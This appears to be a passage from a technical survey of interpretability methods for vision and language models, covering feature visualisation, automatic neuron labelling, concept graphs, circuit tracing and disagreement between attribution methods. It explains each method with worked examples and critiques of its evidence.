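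| Network | Plausibility, MACO (lower is better) | Plausibility, Fourier | FID, MACO (lower is better) | FID, Fourier | Transfer, MACO (higher is better) | Transfer, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 230.68 | 250.25 | 64–96 | 25–61 |
| ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 241.68 | 257.81 | 48–84 | 25–62 |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 312.66 | 318.15 | 82–97 | 20–64 |

MACO did better on every measure and also beat a method that optimises pixels directly. It improved transfer by a large margin, but FID by only 2% to 8%.

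All three scores are higher for images that look natural or typical of their class. Fel, Boissin and colleagues left out methods that use a trained image generator, because a generator pushes its results towards natural images and would automatically score best. The same objection applies less strongly to MACO, which takes its magnitudes from natural images. They also acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse. For example, if a network recognised Labradors by an odd texture that other classifiers ignore, an accurate image of that texture would transfer badly to those classifiers.

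An ablation on FlexiViT removed MACO's components one after another. Its values are on a different scale from those above.

| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
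| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

As the images became more natural, they activated the class less, so there is a trade-off between making an image readable to people and getting close to the true maximum. In the table, MACO without crops and noise had slightly better plausibility than the bare Fourier method but slightly worse FID. Random crops alone accounted for 91 points of FID. MACO's advantage thus comes from combining fixed magnitudes with the two transformations.

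Visualising a CRAFT concept requires only replacing the class logit in $\mathcal{L}_v$ with the alignment between the image's activations and the concept's direction. Fel, Boissin and colleagues did this for a ResNet-50 and placed each concept's generated image beside the real crops that activate the concept most. The scores above were designed only for class logits, so they don't cover these concept images.

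### Starting from a photograph

A generated image gives one general picture of a concept, which may be hard to connect with the photograph at hand. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, therefore start the search from the photograph $x_0$ instead of noise, and exaggerate whatever in it excites the target. They maximise

$$f_v(\tau(x))-\lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(\tau(x))-f_\ell(\tau(x_0))\rVert ,$$

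where $f_v$ is the activation along the target direction and $f_\ell$ stands for the activations of an early layer. The second term keeps the new image close to the photograph as the network processes it, and both images undergo the same random transformation. If $\lambda$ is too small, new patterns spread over the whole picture, and if it is too large, hardly anything changes. Measuring the distance in pixels permits only faint patterns, while measuring it in a late layer lets distortions in.

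With a well-chosen $\lambda$, the results can suggest why a network made a mistake. For example, GoogLeNet mistook a barber's shop for a truck, and the accentuated image turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck. In an archery picture misclassified as "chainsaw", orange-tipped arrows became the handle and their grey shafts became the blade.

But the program also draws things that the network never detected in the photograph. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana inhibited most, "school bus" produced bus-like features in the picture. Conversely, a photograph that already excites the target as much as possible doesn't change. The amount of change therefore doesn't measure how much of a feature was originally present.

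The remedy is to reveal the changes only where an attribution map of the original photograph is high. The maps must use the same scale for all photographs. Suppose the highest attribution to "banana" is 8 in a picture full of bananas and 0.4 in a picture of an iguana. If each picture were scaled separately, as in ordinary heatmaps, both would have fully visible regions. On a scale fixed by many natural images, the iguana's highest value would be only a twentieth of the bananas', and its accentuation would be almost invisible. The method needs attribution because the picture of the iguana would be misleading without the mask.

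To check that the network processes accentuated images normally, Hamblin and colleagues correlated the activations these images produce with those produced by real images of the target class, layer by layer. The correlations were higher than those among the real images themselves, whereas those for ordinary feature visualisations were low. This suggests that the network processes accentuated images much as it does real images of the class, but it is weaker evidence that it processes each one like the original photograph, because an accentuation can excite the network in ways that other pictures of the class do and the original does not.

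They also tested people on difficult cases, in which an image excited a feature strongly but differed from the feature's top examples. Participants had to choose which of two similar images would excite the feature more. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with top examples and 58.4% with accentuations. Hamblin and colleagues report a significant advantage for accentuation ($p = 0.021$), but each average has a standard error of about five points, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Accentuations worked best for 22 features, no explanation for 17 and top examples for 14.

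### Examples that excite a concept and examples that use it

Real images avoid the question of whether the network treats an artificial picture normally. The usual procedure runs a dataset through the network and keeps the images, or crops of them, with the highest activations. Achtibat and colleagues also proposed relevance maximisation, which keeps the images in which the unit contributed most to a chosen class. For a unit $k$ and class $y$, the two methods rank images by

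$$a_k(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_k(x\mid y),$$

where $a_k$ is the activation and $R_k$ the relevance that reaches the unit from the logit of $y$.

The rankings can differ when a network uses one unit for several purposes. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a ResNet-50 that had learned a mop-like concept and used it for both "mop" and "Komondor", a dog with a white corded coat. The numbers below are invented, and relevance is again activation times gradient.

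| Photograph | Activation | Gradient for "Komondor" | Relevance to "Komondor" | Gradient for "mop" | Relevance to "mop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop in a bucket | 9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 2.70 |
| Fringed rug | 8 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Komondor | 6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The mop and the rug are the top examples by activation, so a reader might not guess that the unit has anything to do with dogs. Ranking the examples by relevance to "Komondor" puts the dog first, which shows what the unit does for that class but could also suggest that it detects dogs. A reader needs both sets to see that the unit detects white cords and that the network uses them to recognise a breed.

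At the penultimate layer, the gradient for any one class is the same for every image, so if it is positive, relevance and activation rank the images in the same order. Relevance maximisation can add information only at earlier layers, or when the examples are chosen across several classes.

### Naming every neuron with SemanticLens

Nobody can look through examples for thousands of units. SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, passes the examples to CLIP, which represents pictures and text as points in the same space, so that a picture of a mop lies close to the word "mop". For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens takes about 30 of the images with the highest activations. It uses CRP, the channel-by-channel attribution method described earlier, to crop away regions whose attribution is below 1% of the maximum. The average of the crops' positions in CLIP's space, $\vartheta_k$, then represents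 the neuron. (For vision transformers, it crops with enlarged activation maps instead, which may pick the wrong region because tokens mix.)

The user supplies a list of possible labels. For a label $t$ with position $\vartheta_t$, the score is

$$s(\vartheta_t,\vartheta_k)-s(\vartheta_{\varnothing},\vartheta_k),$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two positions and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ represents an empty text. If "grass" has a similarity of 0.31, "long fur" 0.27 and the empty text 0.25, the scores are 0.06 and 0.02, and the neuron becomes a "grass" neuron. The subtraction is the same for every label of one neuron, so it can't change which label wins. It decides whether any label is good enough, and if none beats the empty text, the neuron stays unnamed. The same score lets a user type "watermark" and search for the neurons that match. CRP then adds how relevant each neuron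 is to a class.

Neurons that matched no label revealed shortcuts in a ResNet-50. Dreyer and colleagues inspected the unlabelled neurons relevant to the class "ox" and found that they responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which appear with oxen in the training images. Automatic labelling alone would have missed these shortcuts because nobody had thought to include them in the list of labels. When the researchers later added such labels and checked 26 other classes, they found that the network relied on some spurious or background concept for every class.

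They tested the shortcuts with artificial images that contained no ox. A single shortcut had little effect on the network's output, but when an image combined a palm tree, a cart and an Indian person, "ox" was among the top five predicted classes more than half the time. This makes the names more credible, because images built from them had the predicted effect.

A second case shows that finding neurons by their labels may miss some of the information a network holds about a concept. Dreyer and colleagues labelled the neurons of a skin-cancer classifier and removed 40 of the 512 in its penultimate layer, which seemed to detect plasters, rulers, red skin and similar artefacts. Reddening the test images still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by over 20%. Only retraining on images with added artefacts made the network much less sensitive to them. Either the labels had missed some neurons,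 or information about redness was spread over neurons with other labels.

### What a word leaves out and what it adds

A word groups things by what they mean to people, which may not be how the network groups them. Over a hundred neurons in the ResNet-50 were related to "dog", and the label doesn't distinguish between them. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are close in meaning but may have quite different functions in a classifier that must tell the animals apart.

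One word is also a poor description of a neuron that responds to several things. SemanticLens can flag such neurons with two scores. Clarity is the average similarity between pairs of a neuron's examples in CLIP's space, and polysemanticity is how far apart the examples are when split into two groups. In studies with more than 218 people, these scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74. They measure how coherent the examples look, so a clear neuron may still have the wrong name.

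TEXTER, which Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) introduced in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, names the evidence for a single prediction instead of a neuron. It joins attribution, feature visualisation and naming in a chain:

1. Integrated gradients finds the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class in this photograph.
2. MACO generates an image that maximises the sum of their activations.
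3. The classifier processes this image, and a simple trained mapping carries the resulting features into CLIP's space.
4. TEXTER compares them with about 130 descriptions and returns the three closest. A language model writes 100 of these from the class name, and a vision-language model writes 30 from the photograph.

For one image of a cat, an older method that uses the features of the whole image produced "cushions", while TEXTER produced "whisker spots". A user can also request an explanation for a class that the classifier did not predict. When a classifier misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER gave "slender antennae" for the wrong class and "slithering through vegetation" for the right one.

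If the generated image preserves the evidence, the classifier should give it the same label as the photograph. A ResNet-50 did so 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. Applying the first two steps to a sparse autoencoder's features raised the transformer's figure to 99% and lowered the ResNet's to 83%. The autoencoder therefore made the chain work on the transformer, whose individual neurons were unsuitable for it. However, a high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the image was optimised to excite units chosen for supporting that class.

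The comparison of words has a similar weakness, because Yamauchi and colleagues scored the words by their similarity to TEXTER's own generated images, and TEXTER had chosen its words for being close to those images. For the ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, against 0.207 for the older method and 0.205 for descriptions picked at random. Yamauchi and colleagues also ran an insertion and deletion test on image regions matched to the words, which is a more direct check of faithfulness.

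Words can also add meaning that the network may not have. TEXTER's answers included "burrowing behavior" for a box turtle and "mating display" for a pair of birds. A classifier trained on still photographs might detect only soil, or two birds side by side, and the ideas of burrowing and mating would come from the list of descriptions. A language model writes most of that list from the class name, so the answers will tend to sound sensible for the class even when the network relied on something else.

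### Lens and the class "espresso"

Fel, Boissin and colleagues built the Lens website, a different tool from SemanticLens, to show concepts without requiring a name for each. For the class "espresso", CRAFT factorises the network's activations into concepts, Sobol indices rank them, and MACO generates an image for each.

The page opens with the generated images in order of importance, a bar chart of the scores and a plot of how similar the concepts are to one another. Clicking on a concept shows the crops of real images that match it best. Further down, the page shows the most similar concepts from other classes, which may help explain why the network confuses two classes.

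Suppose the top concept's generated image contains brown rings, which could be coffee foam or the rims of cups. If the crops show foam in glasses as well as cups, foam is the better interpretation. If every crop also contains a saucer but the generated image doesn't, the saucer may be in the crops only because espresso usually comes with one. Each kind of picture helps the reader interpret the other. Fel, Boissin and colleagues expect the pairing to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already believes, but they did not measure whether it does.

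The Lens site shows that the whole chain can run automatically on a modern network. But neither MACO's scores nor its study with people, which used output units, tested the concept images that Lens displays. Agreement between an image and its crops is also limited evidence, because both come from the same direction. It can support a reading such as "foam" without showing that the network uses foam to recognise espresso.

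That depends on the importance score, and a single bar per concept leaves out some information. The bars are Sobol indices, so they don't show whether a concept counts for or against the class. Fel also uses "espresso" to show how class-level importance breaks down into prevalence and reliability, the measures introduced with the lemon example. A concept that often comes first but leads to many errors could have the same bar as one that comes first less often but rarely leads to errors.

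## Tracing how concepts influence one another across layers

The bars on the Lens page show each concept's effect on the class score, but concepts also affect one another. A texture in an early layer can help produce an object part in a later one, which then raises the class score. To trace such chains, researchers extract a dictionary of concepts at each of several layers, then attribute later concepts, instead of the class score, to earlier ones. This gives a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges measure how much an earlier concept contributed to a later one.

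### The Visual Concept Connectome

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, built such graphs for whole classes. They start with 50 images of a class, such as tow trucks, and a set of layers to study:

1. Divide each image into segments by clustering its activations at the last chosen layer. Divide each segment again using the activations of the layer before, and continue to the earliest layer.
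2. Run each segment through the network with the rest of the picture set to zero, and group the results with k-means, separately for each layer. The cluster centres are the concepts.
3. Score the connection between each earlier concept and each later one.

ACE also clusters segments, but it cuts them out by colour, so they are about the same size at every layer. In the connectome of a ResNet-50, by contrast, the average segment grows from 4% of the image at the first of four layers to 48% at the last.

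The third step extends TCAV. Let $a$ be the earlier layer's activations for a segment of the later concept, $f(a)$ the activations they produce at the later layer, $q$ the centre of the later concept and $v$ the concept activation vector of the earlier one. The sensitivity is

$$S=-\nabla_a\lVert f(a)-q\rVert\cdot v ,$$

which is positive if a small step towards the earlier concept brings the later activations closer to $q$. (The published formula omits the minus sign, but the explanation that goes with it requires one.) The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments for which $S$ is positive. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and drop edges that don't differ significantly from 0.5.

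In a VGG-16, for example, edges run from "wheels" and "asphalt" in the eighth convolutional layer to "wheel on the road" in the ninth. Across ten classes and three networks, the number of concepts peaked at around 20 roughly a third of the way through the network, then fell to about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background.

Like TCAV scores, the edge weights depend only on signs, not magnitudes. Kowal and colleagues checked the weights by averaging them along all paths from a concept to the class. Concepts with higher averages tended to have segments with higher class logits. This supports the graph as a whole more than any single edge. For example, a path with weights of 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67, even though its last step always moves the activations away from the next concept.

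Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet-50 had labelled "rickshaw". They matched each segment of the photograph to the nearest concept in the graphs of the two classes. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the background and the collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. They suggest that this may have caused the error. They don't report covering the hood and running the network again, which would have tested this directly.

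### ICAT, step by step

Kim and colleagues draw what they call an interlayer concept graph for a single image. They extract each layer's concepts with bisecting k-means, which repeatedly splits a cluster in two, and use eight concepts per channel. Each node comes with heatmaps of its effective receptive field, which show the pixels that produced it.

They chose k-means because it rebuilt activations best at most layers. In one middle layer of ResNet-50, its relative error was 0.69, compared with 1.53 for a sparse autoencoder. Replacing every activation with zero would have given a lower error than the autoencoder's, at 1. The autoencoder's poor result probably reflects its training more than a general weakness of autoencoders. In the last two layers tested, it had a lower error than k-means.

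The edge score is called interlayer concept attribution, or ICAT. For a parent concept $q$ at layer $a$ and a child concept $t$ at a later layer $b$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Rebuild the image's activations at layer $a$ as a weighted sum of a few concepts. Call the result $\hat X$, and let $u_{pq}$ be the amount of the parent at position $p$.
2. Run only the layers between $a$ and $b$ on $\hat X$. This gives new activations $\tilde x_i$ at each position $i$ of layer $b$.
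3. Measure how well these point along the child's direction $v_t$, giving more weight to positions where the child's amount $u_{it}$ is large:

$$S=\sum_i u_{it}\cos(\tilde x_i, v_t).$$

4. Use an attribution method to divide $S$ among the amounts at layer $a$, and add up the parent's share over all positions.

With integrated gradients, the fourth step is

$$\mathrm{ICAT}(q\to t)=\sum_p u_{pq}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\alpha \hat X)}{\partial u_{pq}}\,d\alpha .$$

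In an invented example, there is one position, the child concept "striped cat" has an amount of 1, and the intermediate layers are linear with no added constants. The parent "stripes" has an amount of 3 and produces 3 units along the child's direction. The parent "brick wall" has an amount of 4 and produces 4 units at right angles to that direction. The combined activation has a length of 5, so its cosine with the child's direction is 3/5 = 0.6. ICAT assigns 0.384 to "stripes" and −0.384 to "brick wall", because increasing the amount of "brick wall" would turn the activation away from "striped cat".

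The two scores add up to zero instead of 0.6 because the cosine depends only on direction. If the stripes were the only parent, the cosine would be 1 whatever their amount, so their edge would score zero even though they produced the whole child. The effect should be less extreme in real layers, which are nonlinear and add constants, but an ICAT edge still measures how a parent changes the direction of the activations, not how strong it makes the child.

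Kim and colleagues tested five attribution methods in the fourth step: integrated gradients, activation times gradient, LRP, SHAP and DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those for a reference input. They extended concept deletion and insertion to pairs of layers. On 100 ImageNet images, they removed parents from a ResNet-50 layer in order of their scores and recorded the highest cosine between the child and any position at the later layer. This cosine fell fastest with integrated gradients, and also rose fastest with that method when they inserted parents in the same order. The choice of method matters here because concepts interact between hidden layers, unlike at the penultimate layer.

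With integrated gradients, the insertion curve sometimes rose above the alignment obtained with all parents present. This can happen when adding a parent reduces the alignment, as in the example, where the stripes alone give a cosine of 1 and adding the wall lowers it to 0.6. Every run in the test starts from rebuilt activations, so the result doesn't cover anything the dictionary missed.

In one traced error, a network labelled a picture of a tiger cat "boxer". The graph contained two main routes, one from striped faces and legs in the lower half of the picture to "tiger cat", and one from features in the upper half to "boxer". An ordinary heatmap for each label might have shown the same division, but the graph adds the steps in between, such as a "striped feline" concept that fed both "tiger cat" and "tiger" with different strengths. Kim and colleagues don't report deleting the boxer route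 to see whether the label changed, and they say they aren't claiming formal causal identification.

### Sparse feature circuits in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the model's residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process it further.

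Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built concept graphs for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP layers, and wrote each activation vector as

$$x=\sum_i f_i v_i + b+\varepsilon ,$$

where $f_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction and $b$ a constant. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is what the autoencoder failed to rebuild, which was between 1% and 15% of the variance. ICAT discards this remainder. Marks and colleagues keep it in the graph as an error node, so the nodes still account for the whole computation, although nobody can read the error nodes.

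The method scores a node by swapping its value between two sentences. The model should continue "The teacher" with "is" and "The teachers" with "are". The effect of a node is the change in $\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is})$ when the model reads "The teacher" but the node takes its value from "The teachers". Testing every node separately would take too long, so the method estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the node's value by the gradient, averaged over ten points between the two values. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges with effects above a chosen threshold.

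To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and compute

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average difference in log-probability for the circuit, for the full model $M$, or with every node averaged ($\varnothing$). A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison flatters the features, because some of the nodes are error nodes, each of which stands for many dimensions at once. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits made of neurons can be sparse too.

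Feature visualisation has no simple equivalent here, because a program can't change a word gradually as it can change a pixel. Instead, people look at the passages of text that activate a feature most, or at the words the feature makes more likely, and write a short label for it. As with the photographs that activate a feature most, accidental correlations can mislead them, for example if every passage about Texas also mentions oil.

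Marks and colleagues labelled a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", in which the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others detected the start of the clause about the managers, and a third group promoted the matching verb form. The circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21. They had raised the threshold to limit the number of nodes they had to label.

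### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues changed the model that they traced. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. An autoencoder rebuilds its own input, but a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In the cross-layer version, features in one layer can write to all later ones:

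$$z^{l}=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}x^{l}),\qquad \hat y^{l}=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}z^{l'} .$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the MLP at layer $l$, $z^l$ the sparse feature activations, $\hat y^l$ the predicted output and $\phi$ a function that keeps few features active. The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place.

The substitution makes attribution between features simpler. *Paper of the Day*, a reader's summary of the method, explains that the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt. All interactions between features are then linear, so the contributions to a feature's input add up exactly, as concept contributions to the logit do at the penultimate layer. But because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

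The replacement model only approximates the original model. According to Knowledge Atlas' summary *Circuit Tracing*, with the largest transcoder, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Graphs for individual prompts therefore contain error nodes, which supply the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs.

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. According to a review of the paper, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature promoting "Austin" receives an input of 10, of which 5 comes from "Texas", 3 from "capital" and 2 from error nodes. The graph would then explain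 80% of that feature's input, and the rest would have no readable cause.

Even a graph without error nodes would describe the replacement model, which might reach "Austin" by a different route from the original. Researchers therefore test graphs by intervening on features. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the page for an open-source version of the tool, describes setting features to arbitrary values and observing how the output changes. If the Dallas graph is right, replacing the "Texas" features with features for California should change the answer to "Sacramento". A successful intervention supports the path through "Texas" but doesn't rule out paths the graph has missed.

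Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is their own judgement and doesn't measure how much of the computation each graph covers. The published examples probably come from the successful quarter. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

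### Reading connections from learned weights

An attribution graph shows what happened on one prompt. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used cross-layer transcoders to look for connections that hold across all images in three vision transformers: CLIP, DINO and an ordinary ImageNet classifier. A transcoder's weights stay the same after training, so the potential influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

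$$w_{s\to t}=\Big\langle \sum_{l}W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\,W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\Big\rangle ,$$

where the sum covers the layers between them. The weight is large if what $s$ writes to the residual stream points in the direction that $t$ reads.

But two features can have a large weight between them and almost never be active together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply $w_{s\to t}$ by how often both features are active in a dataset. For example, a weight of 2 between features that are active together 1% of the time becomes 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 between features that are active together 40% of the time becomes 0.2. The edges no longer depend on any one image, but they do depend on the dataset as well as the weights.

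Chen and colleagues tested the edges on 50 ImageNet classes by setting each class's ten highest-scoring upstream concepts to their average values and measuring accuracy.

| Concepts removed | CLIP | DINO | ImageNet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten at random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by joint activity alone | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Top ten by weight alone | 48% | 67% | 60% |
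| Top ten by weight × joint activity | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The product picked out the most influential concepts in all three models, by a wide margin for CLIP and a smaller one for DINO.

For a single image, Chen and colleagues calculate edges differently, multiplying the source feature's activation by the gradient of the target feature. They add up the edges over all image patches and keep only the most influential. This graph can show that a wheel feature contributed to "school bus" in one photograph, but it omits connections that the photograph doesn't activate. The weight-based graph can include them. In the ImageNet classifier, it contained a strong link from graffiti to "freight car", although graffiti was rarely active in pictures of freight cars. Chen and colleagues treat this combination of high weight and low joint activity as a sign of a shortcut. The rule could also flag legitimate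 evidence that is merely rare, so someone still has to look at the concept.

They acknowledge that their transcoders mainly capture MLP pathways and reflect attention only indirectly. This is a considerable gap for vision transformers, where attention moves information between patches.

### What a graph adds to a ranked list

A ranked list of concepts can show that "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" all mattered to the answer, but not that "Dallas" mattered because it activated "Texas". A graph can show this link, and researchers can test it by holding the "Texas" features fixed. Changing "Dallas" should then affect the answer much less. A graph can also show early concepts that a list for the last layer would leave out. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a small area of red contributed to a "bird chest" concept and through it to the label "house finch".

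Most of the tests on image models don't check these additional claims. Chen and colleagues removed whole concepts and measured accuracy, which is also how one would test a ranked list. They compared their selection with random concepts and with two simpler edge scores, but not with the ten concepts that ordinary attribution ranks highest for the class. Their results show that the graph finds important concepts, but not that it finds them better than a list would.

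The number of possible edges grows quickly with the size of the dictionaries. With eight concepts per channel, two late blocks of ResNet-50 with 1,024 and 2,048 channels have 8,192 and 16,384 concepts, and about 134 million possible edges between them. Kim and colleagues' main display shows only the top five concepts per layer and three that the classes share. Chen and colleagues extract a small subgraph for each class because they consider the full graph too complex for people to interpret. Computing time can also limit the level of detail. Kowal and colleagues needed about 15 minutes on one graphics processor to compute a connectome of four layers, and 36 hours for one of all layers.

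Reading a circuit also takes time, though Kowal, Kim and their colleagues didn't measure how much. If someone spent two minutes on each node of the 86-node circuit for verb agreement, labelling it would take almost three hours. The labelled circuit would account for about a fifth of the model's performance on one type of sentence, and lowering the threshold to capture more of it would add nodes to label.

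## Comparing and merging explanations that disagree

Every importance score, heatmap and graph edge described so far depends on an attribution method, and another method may rank the same pixels or concepts differently. Someone who gets different rankings from several methods has to choose one, merge them or treat the disagreement as a warning. Two heatmaps are the simplest to compare, because their scores at least refer to the same pixels.

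### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared most about whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores could not be compared across methods. For example, LIME's scores are the coefficients of a small linear model that approximates the network near one input, while SHAP's scores divide up the predicted probability.

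Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. Stricter versions also require a feature to have the same rank or sign in both. The team applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP scores) and four gradient methods.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
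| Criminal defendants, 7 features | Rank correlation, all 15 pairs of methods | Negative for several defendants in 10 of the 15 pairs |
| News sentences | Same word at the same rank among the top 11 | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs, split into segments | Rank correlation, LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, single pixels | Rank correlation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

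The last two rows differ in both the methods and the unit, so they don't show that segments alone produce agreement. When there are few features, rankings can also agree substantially by chance. For the defendants, feature agreement compared the top five of seven features. Two random rankings would share 25/7 ≈ 3.6 of their top five on average, for a score of 0.71.

Among the gradient methods tested on the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures what would change the score, while the second estimates what produced it, which may account for much of the disagreement.

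Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of their reasons were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition favour plausible explanations over faithful ones, and would tend to discard a heatmap that showed the network using an unexpected shortcut.

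In the study, 14 participants said they had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. Twelve of them (86%) resolved these disagreements by arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring faithfulness.

### When two attributions contradict each other

Two explanations of a loan denial could both be correct even if a bankruptcy counts towards the denial in one and against it in the other. One interviewee who had seen such a pair called it a clear disagreement. Suppose each bankruptcy adds 0.1 to the denial score, and the applicant has had one. The bankruptcy contributes +0.1 compared with an applicant who has had none, but −0.1 compared with a group of rejected applicants who have had two on average.

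In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify attribution methods by five choices: the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path from the baseline to the input, the random changes made to the input, and the quantity that a method passes back through the network. They argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

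The meaning of "absent" can matter even in a simple network. Suppose a network scores a photograph 1 if it contains a floppy ear and 0 otherwise. Half of all photographs contain both a floppy ear and a muzzle, and the other half contain neither. The average score is 0.5, and a photograph of a dog scores 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to explain.

If hiding a part means replacing it without regard to the rest of the picture, hiding the muzzle changes nothing and the ear gets the whole 0.5. If it means averaging over photographs that match whatever is still visible, a visible muzzle implies an ear, so SHAP gives each part 0.25. The first scores describe what the network computes, and the second describe how informative each part is about the output. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a similar example with correlated features, and also traces disagreements to interactions between features.

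Even a single method can give conflicting results. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, attributes some disagreement to parameter settings such as the baseline. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed, varies the model, and finds that models with the same predictions can get different attributions. This isn't necessarily an error, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

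A disagreement between two methods shows that something is wrong only when both are meant to estimate the same quantity for the same model, output and baseline. If one method estimates that covering the ears with grey would lower the Labrador score by 0.5 and another estimates 0.1, at least one of them is wrong, and covering the ears will show which. If the methods use different baselines, no experiment can decide between the baselines until someone specifies what comparison they want to make.

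### Averaging and weighting

When methods do estimate the same quantity, averaging can cancel their errors. Let $t$ be the true value, $e_1,\dots,e_k$ the methods' estimates and $\bar e$ their average. Then

$$(\bar e-t)^2=\frac1k\sum_i(e_i-t)^2-\frac1k\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2 .$$

The squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. This follows from writing each error $e_i-t$ as $(e_i-\bar e)+(\bar e-t)$, where $e_i$ is an estimate, $\bar e$ is the average estimate and $t$ is the true value, then squaring and averaging over the estimates. The cross terms cancel because the deviations $e_i-\bar e$ add up to zero.

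Suppose the true importance of a region is 0.5.

| Estimates | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The estimates 0.3 and 0.7 err in opposite directions, so their average, 0.5, is exactly right. The estimates 0.7 and 0.9 are both too high, and averaging can't remove a bias that they share. Their average, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.04 for the estimate of 0.7 alone. The squared error of the average is never larger than the methods' average squared error, but it can be larger than that of the best method, and the user usually doesn't know which method is best.

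In practice, nobody knows the true importance of a pixel. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, therefore judge a heatmap by how well it predicts the effect of changing the picture. Their measure, infidelity, is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

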